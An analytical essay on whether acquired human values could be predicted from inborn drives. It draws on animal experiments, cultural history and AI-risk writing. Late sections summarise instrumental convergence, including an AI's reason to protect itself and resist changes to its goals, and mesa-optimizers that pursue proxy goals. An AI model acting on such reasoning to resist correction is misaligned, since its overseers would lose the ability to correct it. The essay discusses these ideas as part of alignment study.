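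Money can buy food, drink, warmth and company, so at any moment a person is likely to need something it can buy. The desire for money should therefore be harder to extinguish than the desire for a token that buys only grapes. DeFulio et al. note that the few laboratory tests of this idea produced weak and short-lived effects. They suspect the tests were poorly designed, because they used a brief signal that ended before the reward came, and they recommend using tokens instead.

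An acquired want can also last because nothing ever tests it. In the chimpanzee example, the token lost value only when the animal used it and got no food. Allport mentions people who develop a lifelong phobia after a single terrible experience in an accident or a battle. Someone who avoids everything connected with the accident never finds out that most of it is harmless. This explains lasting fears much better than lasting pursuits, since the miser handles his coins every day and still wants them.

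Or the want may still bring a reward that the observer has overlooked. The banker may miss the company of the crew, or the admiration that sailors get on shore. To know whether a motive has outlived its inborn rewards, one would need a full list of them, and "food, warmth, shelter and sex" is incomplete.

### The cloth mother and the wire mother

Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys are the best-known demonstration that such a list is too short. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) reports that psychologists commonly believed an infant's love for its mother was a derived drive. On this view, the infant learns to value its mother because she brings milk and relieves pain, much as Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to value chips.

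Harlow gave each of eight newborn macaques two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were heated, so warmth could not explain a preference. Four of the infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. If love came from feeding, each infant should have become attached to whichever mother fed it.

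Throughout 165 days of testing, the infants spent far more time on the cloth mother, whichever mother gave milk. Those that fed from the wire mother lost interest in her as they grew, although every meal should have strengthened the tie. In a film whose transcript Macmillan publishes, Harlow shows one of these infants, number 106, and reports that it spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother.

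Four other monkeys grew up with no artificial mother until they were 250 days old and eating solid food. When Harlow then attached a cloth mother and a wire mother to their cages, the monkeys screamed and kept as far away as possible for 12 to 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one, though neither had ever fed them.

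The infants also went to the cloth mother for safety. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) describes frightening them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, including those that had nursed on the wire one. Infants placed alone in a strange room often froze, rocked and cried. When the cloth mother was there, their score for such behaviour fell by half, and they used her as a base for exploring.

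Harlow also argued from how long the attachment lasted. Secondary reinforcers soon lose their power when the food stops, but the monkeys still rushed to the cloth mother months after he had taken her away. The comparison is not quite fair, because in many of the later tests they could still hug her soft cloth body. A token that could still be exchanged for an occasional grape would also keep some value. The feeding comparison doesn't have this weakness and is enough to show that the attachment did not come from hunger.

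Softness seems to be rewarding to an infant monkey from birth, so the attachment to a cloth mother grew out of a drive that the usual list omits. Experience determined the particular object. One early infant lived for 180 days with a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball, because Harlow had not had time to make a face. When it later got two mothers with painted faces, it turned both heads round to see the blank side, and did so again every time someone turned them back. This is a single animal, but a list of monkey instincts would not have included its preference for a blank wooden head.

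### A longer list of drives

Curiosity also belongs on the list. Harlow cites Robert Butler's finding that adult monkeys shut in a dim box would open a door hour after hour just to look out. Harlow's own laboratory saw the same persistence in a three-day-old monkey, which had had little time to learn that looking around leads to food. These findings give some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people are born taking pleasure in discovery, though looking out of a box is much simpler than proving a theorem.

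For people, the most important omission may be the wish to be accepted by others. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, find that this wish motivates people to attend to their appearance, conform, achieve things and gather resources that others need. It has a simple evolutionary explanation. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* starts from the fact that foragers' survival depended on how much their companions valued them, since this affected who would help them. On this view, feelings such as pride and shame may be how the mind estimates the social harm or benefit of an act.

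Much of the culture that seems far removed from hunger is then closer to the wish to be valued, which is also a basic drive. Premise 1's claim that the basic drives are few is therefore doubtful, and measuring the second gap from "eating and shelter" makes it look wider than it is.

A theorist can also propose too many instincts. Adding one for each new human interest explains nothing, and Allport complained that the lists of his day disagreed even about how many basic motives there were. An inborn drive needs evidence apart from the adult behaviour it is supposed to explain. Newborn monkeys provide such evidence for two drives, because they respond almost at once to softness and to the chance to look around. The evidence for an inborn desire for status is more indirect.

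### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

Some acquired wants begin with bodily needs, and an experiment on salt tested how independent of those needs they become. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall as a sound played. Each time, a tube then delivered a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

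The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, although that much salt had always disgusted them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt balance recovered, the salt lever lost some of its new attraction.

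A temporal-difference learner could not have done this. Its estimate for the lever would have been strongly negative, and would have risen only after it had tasted salt in the new state and been rewarded. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how much to want something each time the cue appears. In the model they use, the brain adds a term, log κ, to the remembered reward, where κ depends on the present state of the body. If that state is the same as in training, κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the remembered value does not change. In a state of need, κ is larger and can turn a negative value positive.

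Judging by the rats' past experience alone, an observer would have expected them to avoid the lever. Knowing only that animals short of sodium crave salt, and that the lever signaled salt, would have been enough to predict that they would want it. In this case, an inborn drive was a better guide to what the animals would want than everything they had experienced.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, compares the two kinds in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*. In one study, hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When the rats were thirsty in a later test, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had already had a chance to drink sugar water while thirsty. In another study, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry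 still pressed it often when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

Byrnes suspects that distance from the outcome explains the difference. The flap is right next to the food, whereas the food lever is several steps away. The salt lever was also close to its outcome, since the salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted. If he is right, the body's needs can immediately change a want for something close to the outcome, but can change a want for something further away only after more experience. A full rat that keeps working for food it won't eat resembles Mill's miser on a small scale, and most higher goals are much further removed from food than the rat's lever.

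### Steering and learning

Byrnes explains these results by dividing the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits with rules such as "if short of salt, then salt is good". The Learning Subsystem starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. It sends predictions to the Steering Subsystem, which responds with signals of reward or displeasure. In the salt experiment, the learned prediction "salt is coming" stayed the same, but the inborn response to it changed.

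Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. A person can desire anything they can think of, including world peace. But Byrnes holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that does not match a real pattern in the rewards. In this respect, desires are like Wolfe's poker chip. Byrnes explains lasting higher goals by proposing a longer list of inborn drives, several dozen in all, and claiming that thoughts alone can set some of them off.

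Byrnes uses fear of spiders as an example. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that detects the belief that a spider is hiding behind the sofa. If only the sight caused displeasure, people would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. He proposes that the inborn circuit also receives learned predictions, so the belief causes real displeasure and the learned fear doesn't wear off.

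Byrnes thinks the same holds for approval. People find it rewarding when those they like or admire think well of them, and also when they merely imagine it. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that a typical person may imagine this 10,000 times a day, and that we call the resulting feeling pride. Pride could sustain a goal for years without any outward reward, even in someone nobody admires, because they can still imagine an admirer. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says that someone saving up for a car feels this pride immediately, though they seem to be accepting discomfort now for a benefit later.

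The drive for approval can lead people to take pride in being honest, ruthless or good at skateboarding, depending on whom they look up to. Sympathy, Byrnes's other main social drive, can also produce different values. It makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which can help make a principle against all suffering seem right, but it also rewards people for looking away or for coming to see the sufferer as less than a person. An abolitionist and a comfortable neighbour who never thought about slaves could have had equally strong sympathy drives. Social drives help explain where higher goals come from, but to predict those goals, a forecaster would also need to know whom people admired and whose suffering they noticed, and much of that depends on culture.

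This account is partly conjecture. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found some of the groups of neurons he proposes. It is also very hard to rule out, in any particular case, a reward that people can give themselves thousands of times a day without noticing.

### Shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed a different account, shard theory, in a series of essays in 2022. Like Byrnes, they assume that the brain learns most of what it knows under the influence of inborn rewards, but they take those rewards to be cruder than he does. When a toddler happens to drink some juice and finds it sweet, the reward strengthens whatever led to the drinking, such as reaching for the carton on seeing it. With repetition this becomes a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. An adult's values are a large collection of shards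 that sometimes compete, and they are about things like juice, friends or honesty rather than reward itself.

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes could not have directly specified most of these values, or many human biases. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree inside a trained artificial network, because training can put it anywhere. Similarly, genes can't wire a circuit to detect thoughts of death and respond with fear, because the brain learns the concept of death and genes can't specify in advance where those thoughts will be.

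The argument counts against direct wiring but leaves indirect methods open. Genes can attach rewards to things that the senses detect without learning, such as soft cloth or the taste of salt, and experience can then build concepts around them. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticizes shard theory using behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences between people. But genes can make people's values differ without specifying any value. Someone born with a stronger response to praise, for example, will have different experiences as a child and may end up with different aims. Byrnes makes a similar point about personality.

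If Turner is right, half of premise 1 still holds. The inborn drives may number in the dozens, but none of them can be about theorems or slavery, because a genome has no way to specify such things. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything one adult wants would take millions or billions.

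Byrnes and the shard theorists differ most over what makes an acquired value last. Byrnes holds that it must keep predicting reward. In shard theory, a value also influences what a person does next, and so which rewards the person receives and learns from. Someone who loves his family may refuse a drug because he expects that it would make him stop caring about them, and refusing keeps the drug from changing him. Byrnes counts shard theory among the explanations of human restraint that he finds wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying.

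The two accounts differ about why the retired chef still makes her sauce. According to Byrnes, something must still be rewarding her, perhaps the taste or the thought of a friend enjoying it, and her devotion would eventually fade if all such rewards stopped. According to shard theory, her love of cooking brings her back to the kitchen each morning, which helps keep that love alive. Watching her cook would not show which account is right, because cooking brings her the rewards in either case.

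## What culture added, and how much of it could have been predicted

Both accounts of the chef assume she had a kitchen to train in. She also needed butter, copper pans and customers who could tell a good sauce from a poor one, and she owed nearly all of this to other people, most of them long dead. Rewards and habits may explain how someone comes to love cooking, geometry or prayer, but only if earlier generations developed these things and passed them on. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

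### Copying without understanding

Manioc, an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then let the solid part stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough poison to do harm over many years. Even a clever cook could see her family thriving and conclude that boiling was enough, while slowly poisoning them. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

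People who copy faithfully are safer here than people who think for themselves, and children do copy faithfully. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps, such as poking a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was transparent and the poking visibly achieved nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children kept doing it. A child who learns to wash the roots and to say a prayer over them can't tell which of the two makes the food safe, so the child has reason to keep doing both.

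Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who modelled cultural change mathematically in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), add that people choose whom to copy. A young hunter can see that one man brings home more meat than the others but cannot tell whether the reason is his arrows, his patience or his charms, so the easiest course is to copy all three. Admiration for something can then lead people to admire it even more. On the Micronesian island of Pohnpei, men won prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts. Some took a dozen men to carry and were far larger than anyone needed for food.

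Copying can even spread a habit that leaves people with fewer children. Boyd and Richerson thought this might help explain falling birth rates, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that a tenth of couples put study before family and have two children, while the rest have three. If all children copied their parents, the studious share would fall to 6.9 percent in the next generation. Now suppose that one child in four copies a teacher instead, and that studious people are nine times as likely as others to become teachers. Half the teachers are then studious, and the studious share rises to about 18 percent in one generation and 26 percent in two. It levels off at around two thirds, even though studious couples still have fewer children. Monasteries are the extreme case, since monks may have many pupils but no children.

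Division of labour widens the range of things people can take up. A village where everyone grows food has no full-time glazier, so nobody there spends forty years caring about blue glass. Institutions also reward some pursuits and not others. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians challenged each other to public contests, and a winner could attract pupils and patrons. In 1535 Antonio Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia set each other thirty problems, and Tartaglia won because he had worked out how to solve Fior's cubic equations. The contestants wanted to win, which is an ordinary social motive, but the contests gave them a reason to spend their time on cubic equations.

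### When a side effect becomes an aim

The solution of the cubic had a consequence nobody was looking for. For some equations with ordinary answers, using the formula requires taking square roots of negative numbers. These roots were an embarrassment at first, but Rafael Bombelli worked out rules for them in a 1572 book, and later mathematicians studied them for their own sake.

The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt thought that human purposes commonly develop in this way. In his *Ethics* (1886) he called it the heterogony of ends, meaning roughly that ends arise from something other than themselves. An action always has effects beyond those the person had in mind. People welcome some of these effects and start acting to bring them about, which has further effects they did not foresee. A farmer might walk to market to sell eggs, enjoy the company, and later go for the company even when he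 has no eggs to sell. If enough people do the same, a fiddler might find it worth coming, and within a generation the village might have a regular dance.

Unlike Mill's miser, who wanted money from the beginning as a means, the farmer did not want company at all when he first set out, so a list of his purposes that morning would not have included it. Wundt's principle explains how a series of sensible steps can lead to something that nobody intended at the start.

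An outcome can be predictable even if nobody intended it. The farmer didn't foresee the dance because he was thinking about eggs, but a neighbour who had watched markets grow in other villages might have foreseen it easily. Wundt's principle is about what people intend, whereas premise 3 of the argument from instincts is about what an observer could work out.

### From grain accounts to literature

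The best-documented example of such a sequence comes from Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq. From about 8000 BC, people there made small clay cones, balls and discs. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat has argued that these were counters, each standing for an animal or a quantity of grain, though other specialists doubt that the earliest ones formed a single system. By about 3500 BC, officials were sealing tokens inside hollow clay balls, apparently as a tamper-proof record. Because a sealed ball hides its contents, they sometimes pressed the tokens into its wet surface first. The marks alone then recorded what was inside, so a flat piece of clay would work just as well.

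Shortly before 3200 BC, administrators in the city of Uruk were drawing signs on clay tablets. The great majority of the early tablets are accounts of things like barley, sheep and beer. Most of the others are lists of words, which helped train new scribes, and none of the early tablets contains a story.

Scribes keeping accounts had to record people's names, which are hard to draw. They got round this by using a sign for its sound. The Sumerian word for "arrow" sounded like the word for "life", so a picture of an arrow could stand for both. As scribes did this more often, they became able to write down anything people could say. By about 2500 BC, some seven hundred years after the first accounts, they were writing hymns to temples and a father's advice to his son.

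Schools carried the process further. Around 1750 BC, pupils in Babylonia learned to write by copying poems in Sumerian, which nobody spoke at home any more. Knowing the old texts marked a man as educated. In the seventh century BC, the Assyrian king Ashurbanipal collected tablets from across his empire and boasted that he could read inscriptions from before the Flood.

At each stage people solved a problem left by the stage before, and only the first problem had much to do with food. People surely told stories and sang to their gods long before anyone recorded sheep on clay, so the love of a good story didn't come from accounting. But writing made it possible to care about a text itself, and people began to want the exact words, compare copies, collect tablets and study a dead language to read them. Those aims were new, and no list of inborn drives would have included them.

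Grain accounts did not have to lead to written poetry. The Inca ran an empire of perhaps ten million people with records on knotted cords called khipu. Some khipu may have recorded stories as well as numbers, but as far as anyone can tell, the Inca never turned them into a script that could record ordinary speech. An observer watching officials count barley in Uruk could not have confidently predicted that their records would lead to poetry.

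### Two aliens and the apes

The two aliens who try to forecast human values from early apes, Klurl and Trapaucius, come from Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are in the position of the forecaster in premise 3. According to the book's online supplement, they would have to foresee both that the apes' descendants would argue about morals and how those arguments would go.

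In October 2025 Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety*, a much longer dialogue with the same characters, who are now machines. Long ago Trapaucius seeded the Earth with a simple self-copying chemical. When he last checked, 20,000 years before the story begins, the "fleshlings" it produced were hunting with bows and arrows. Klurl fears they may have nuclear weapons by now. Trapaucius finds this absurd, because they needed a million years to get from fire to the bow. He also argues that no fleshling lives long enough to learn all the skills a bomb requires, or is strong enough to spin a centrifuge. Klurl replies that they could find other sources of power and divide up the work, with each worker understanding only the neighbouring jobs. When the two machines arrive, they find that the fleshlings have thousands of nuclear warheads.

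Trapaucius had assumed that the fleshlings would keep progressing at their past rate. Pope's explanation for the sudden rise in human abilities, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, suggests why this would fail. For most of the past, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on a substantial part of what they knew, learning began to accumulate, and earlier rates of progress were no longer a guide to later ones.

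The longest part of the dialogue is about motives. Trapaucius expects the fleshlings to hand over their precious metals, because machines design their children to accept correction from their makers, and he has seen young fleshlings obey their parents. Klurl objects that other motives could produce the same obedience. He suggests "love", "imitation" and "respect", none of which need extend to a stranger who arrives in a spaceship. He calculates that if machine-style obedience is ten times as likely as any single alternative, but there are a thousand alternatives, its chance is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. When Trapaucius suggests that culture might produce the obedience even if biology did not, Klurl asks why culture should lead to obedience rather than something else.

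Some readers thought the story was rigged because Klurl's specific guesses, such as markets and love, keep turning out to be right, although nothing he knows singles them out. One reader compared this to a tale in which a man fears that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, refutes his friend's silly reasons for doubting it, and then sees that number come up. Refuting bad arguments against an outcome doesn't make it likely. A defender of the story replied that Klurl never predicts love or markets. He only denies that Trapaucius can rule them out, and says that "I don't know" can be the better answer. His examples are real so that human readers can see that such things are possible.

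The reply saves Klurl's logic but limits what the dialogue shows. If he only refuses to rule things out, the dialogue is a warning against overconfidence, and it leaves open how well a careful forecaster could have done. Another reader noticed that love and respect are fairly close to what Trapaucius expected, and that someone who can name them in advance has come quite close to the truth. The calculation has a similar weakness. Its answer depends on there being a thousand alternatives that differ in ways that matter, and Klurl assumes that number. If nine hundred of them would have led people to treat Trapaucius in much the same way, an observer could predict the treatment without knowing the motive behind it.

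### Bear fat, honey and salt

Chapter 4 also describes aliens trying to forecast what foods people would love. Knowing that human taste buds evolved to seek energy and salt, they might predict raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. People buy ice cream instead. Quirk sums this up in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* by describing ice cream as an arbitrary-looking choice among all the possible calorie-rich foods.

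In *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, the blogger aggliu describes testing the forecast in November 2025 by serving the dish at a gathering of bloggers, with the fat rendered for fear of parasites. Six of the ten or so tasters rated it out of ten, and rated ice cream from memory. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one liked them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5. The sample was small, and the six were volunteers who knew the point of the test. Yudkowsky replied that if bear fat were that good, supermarkets would sell it.

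One commenter thought that the aliens could also have predicted what supermarkets sell. The commenter argued that bears are hard to farm, while grazing animals give milk, and that a bowlful of pure fat makes people queasy, while the fat in cream is already mixed with water and is easier to digest. A second commenter replied that this is easy to say once you know the answer, and asked for an equally good prediction about something the first did not already know. The first answered that forecasting from the distant past is the wrong exercise, and that the aliens would learn more by feeding fat to a few humans and watching.

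A third commenter raised a more serious objection, that people may like bear fat more than ice cream and mostly eat ice cream for practical reasons, such as cows being easier to keep than bears. If so, the aliens were right about what people want, and human diets should move closer to the forecast as technology removes the practical obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares need the opposite to be true, because they expect a machine's wants to look stranger as it gains the power to satisfy them.

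The aliens' forecast was also less bad than it sounds. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that people like ice cream but not jet fuel. The forecast "something fatty and sweet" was correct, and it ruled out nearly everything in the world. A forecaster can predict the right class without knowing which member of it will become popular. But ice cream satisfies an inborn taste, so it only tests predictions about the first gap. Premise 3 requires cases in which people acquired a new aim.

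### What happened more than once

Human culture developed in something like a repeated trial. People reached the Americas more than 13,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, and their descendants had almost no contact with the other hemisphere until 1492. When Spanish soldiers entered Mexico in 1519, they easily recognized the kings, priests, taxes, markets, schools, books and pyramids they found there, though they had never seen these particular ones.

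| Activity | Separate beginnings | How they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | South-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes | Wheat and barley; rice and millet; taro and bananas; maize; potatoes and quinoa |
| Writing | Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and its neighbours | Earliest surviving uses: accounts; questions put to ancestors and gods; dates and names |
| Monuments | Egypt, Peru, Mexico | Tombs for kings; platforms for ceremonies; platforms for temples |

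The table also shows that the same activity can begin in different ways. The oldest surviving Chinese texts are on the bones and shells that kings used for divination, so writing did not always begin with bookkeeping, unless earlier Chinese bookkeeping records have rotted away.

Repetition is evidence of a common cause, but a forecaster would still have had to know what that cause was. Hunger was the same in the ice age, when nobody farmed, as in the ten thousand years afterwards, when people took up farming on several continents. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and that once it settled, competition between groups made farming hard to avoid. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses agriculture as an example of a great change that came about through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it.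 A group that farmed could feed more people on the same land, and its neighbours had to farm too, move away or lose. If this is right, a forecaster could have predicted farming better by studying climate and competition than by studying appetites.

Farming is a means, however, and cities can arise without anyone wanting one, so monuments are better evidence about aims. So are the traits that the anthropologist Donald Brown listed in *Human Universals* (1991) as present in every society anthropologists have described, including music, dance, jokes, gossip, bodily decoration, myths and rites for the dead. Brown cautioned that a universal need not be inborn. People everywhere cook with fire, perhaps because someone learned to very long ago and everyone's ancestors kept doing it. Still, an alien who had studied a dozen human societies could have confidently predicted that the next one would have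 songs, but not what they would be about.

Vows of celibacy, which look like the hardest case to predict, also arose more than once. Buddhist and Jain monks in India were taking them several centuries before Christian hermits went into the Egyptian desert. The monks wanted release from the cycle of rebirth, while the hermits wanted to come closer to God. Mainstream Judaism and Islam expect religious people to marry. An observer who knew how pupils copy teachers might have guessed that some admired groups would give up sex, but could hardly have guessed in which religions.

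Mathematics is a less clear case. Babylonian scribes knew the rule about the sides of a right-angled triangle more than a thousand years before Pythagoras, and ancient Indian and Chinese texts contain it too. Chinese mathematicians also gave reasons for their methods. But the practice of deriving a whole body of theorems from a few stated assumptions seems to have begun only once, in Greece. An observer could probably have predicted that any society with taxes and fields to measure would develop skill with numbers, but could not have safely predicted that it would develop a deductive system like Euclid's.

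All these trials used the same kind of brain, so they can't show what a different kind of mind would do. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* essay *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that any capable mind has to find things out, but needn't do it the way humans do. People do it partly because they enjoy it and value knowledge for its own sake. Another mind could estimate how useful a piece of information was likely to be and investigate whenever that justified the effort. It could learn from experience that odd noises are usually worth investigating, without ever enjoying the investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the human attitude to a love of opening car doors, which wouldn't make anyone better at getting to the shops. They allow that machines might come to value some of their useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, but they see no reason to expect the same ones.

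### Was the end of slavery an accident?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that moral concern for everyone, which many people regard as humanity's best achievement, depended on a series of accidents. The first was biological. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way for this ability to evolve was for each brain to use itself as a model of other brains. People partly feel what they model, so they wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Friendship, romance and family love then merged into a general goodwill. Evolution might have worked differently on another planet. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became sociable might have instincts tuned to exact degrees of kinship, feeling more for a relative who shares half their genes than for one who shares an eighth, and nothing for strangers.

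Kindness towards companions is obviously useful to any creature whose luck varies. A forager who finds far more than she can eat loses little by sharing it with one who found nothing, and next month their luck may be reversed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks it would not be very surprising if an intelligent social species from another planet showed loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and some concern for reputation. These are reasons to expect co-operation within a group, but sharing as insurance gives nobody a reason to care about a stranger who can never repay them.

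The second accident was religious. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would be ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism helped end slavery. Christians believed that all human beings were equal in the eyes of Heaven because God had made them. The belief may have spread partly because Christians sent out missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have reached the same conclusion by any route, though they would like to think so. They add that nobody has yet seen whether a society can keep such values for a century or two without a religion to support them.

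Good evidence supports part of this. Nine of the twelve founders of the British committee formed in 1787 to abolish the slave trade were Quakers, a small Christian sect absent from most countries. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution also mattered, because it gave people in Britain new reasons to care about their country's moral standing. The philosopher William MacAskill draws on such work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition might easily not have happened.

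But Christians had believed in the equality of souls for some seventeen centuries without concluding that they must free their slaves. The Church of England's own missionary society owned a slave plantation in Barbados. The belief was not enough, and it may not have been necessary either. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle mentioned people who held that slavery was contrary to nature. The Chinese philosopher Mozi had already taught equal concern for all, and an early Buddhist text forbids lay followers to trade in human beings. Enslaved people also didn't need a doctrine about all mankind to object to their own enslavement. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they had risen and largely freed themselves before the revolutionary government of France, which was hostile to the Church, abolished slavery in the French colonies in 1794.

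If economic change ended slavery, abolition would have been more predictable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade when the West Indian colonies were declining. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807, and that the ban cost Britain dearly.

The idea that everyone counts therefore arose several times, in societies with different religions. A lasting mass movement of free people against slavery may have arisen only once. Later abolitions are poor evidence of whether such a movement would have arisen independently elsewhere, because Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to follow, and reformers everywhere copied one another. With a single case, historians can describe how the movement arose but can't say how likely it was. Yudkowsky and Soares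 guess they would be saddened, though not shocked, if only 1 percent of alien species turned out to care about others unlike themselves. The historical record can't confirm or refute a figure like that.

### Known ends, unknown moves

Writers on AI also discuss a kind of unpredictability that doesn't involve new aims. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if its final goals are known. For the proof, he supposes that someone could predict every decision the system makes. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent than any person.

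This rules out predicting all of the system's decisions, but a person could still predict many of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Similarly, a weak player facing a grandmaster can be quite sure of losing while wrongly predicting almost every move.

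Premise 3 describes the reverse situation, in which an observer knows where someone started but can't predict what that person will end up wanting, so a proof about means doesn't support it. Yampolskiy mentions a result that fits the history of culture fairly well. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple grid-based programs whose detailed behaviour can't be predicted without running them step by step, and found that some become predictable when viewed more coarsely. Similarly, it may be easier to predict that a society will build temples and collect taxes than to predict which gods it will worship or what its tax rates will be.

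### From goals back to drives

Another argument resembles the argument from instincts but runs in the opposite direction, from final goals to basic drives. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's machines that all need factories. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would still need electricity.

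The argument from instincts tries to explain how creatures with drives like hunger came to care about things like theorems. Omohundro and Bostrom reason in the opposite direction, starting with a goal such as proving theorems and deriving instrumental goals that partly resemble hunger. Bostrom dislikes calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge that tugs at the will. Most people file a tax return every year, and it serves many of their goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Hunger, by contrast, persists even in people who are trying to lose weight. An animal has it whether or not it serves the animal's other goals, whereas an instrumental goal should disappear as soon as it stops being useful.

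One of Bostrom's convergent goals bears directly on the second gap. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. An agent that acted on this reason would resist the process Wundt described, and would treat a growing fondness for some side effect as a fault to correct. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals to win the trust of others or because it wanted to become more compassionate. He also observes that people often seem content to let their final values drift. The chef may have taken her first job for the wages, and she probably did nothing to prevent herself from coming to love the work.

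## What in a machine corresponds to an instinct

The chef inherited her hunger and acquired her love of sauces over twenty years in kitchens. According to premise 4 of the argument from instincts, a machine is related to its low-level instructions as the chef is to her hunger. A machine also develops in stages, as engineers write code, an algorithm adjusts the weights, and people use the finished system. Writers on AI have matched these stages with evolution, birth and upbringing in several incompatible ways, so their forecasts differ.

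### Rival correspondences

Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and if it produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. In their comparison, a plant only carries out responses that natural selection has already picked. A human brain searches, so people can do things that none of their ancestors did, such as building computers, and can do them for their own goals.

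To show how a machine's goals might differ from its designers', they imagine training an agent in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well, so training favours neither. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent that seeks red things will ignore the doors. The reward corresponds to reproduction, and the attraction to red corresponds to hunger.

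In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares training to what a person learns in one lifetime, rather than to evolution. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In his example of an agent that learns to play Pac-Man, the engineers correspond to evolution, their code to the human genome, and the trained agent to an adult.

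For several reasons, Byrnes expects engineers, not an automated search, to design the learning algorithm of an advanced AI. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves instead of evolving it. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms by hand. He argues that this makes sense because such algorithms rest on a few simple principles and take a long time to run, so trying out millions of variants would take far too much computation. By contrast, the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph run quickly but are far too complicated for anyone to write down.

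He also expected advanced AI to keep learning as it worked, as people do, but this part of his forecast has been less accurate. The leading systems are still language models, and Heylighen points out that their weights stay frozen after training. But the analogy between training and a human lifetime doesn't depend on that forecast.

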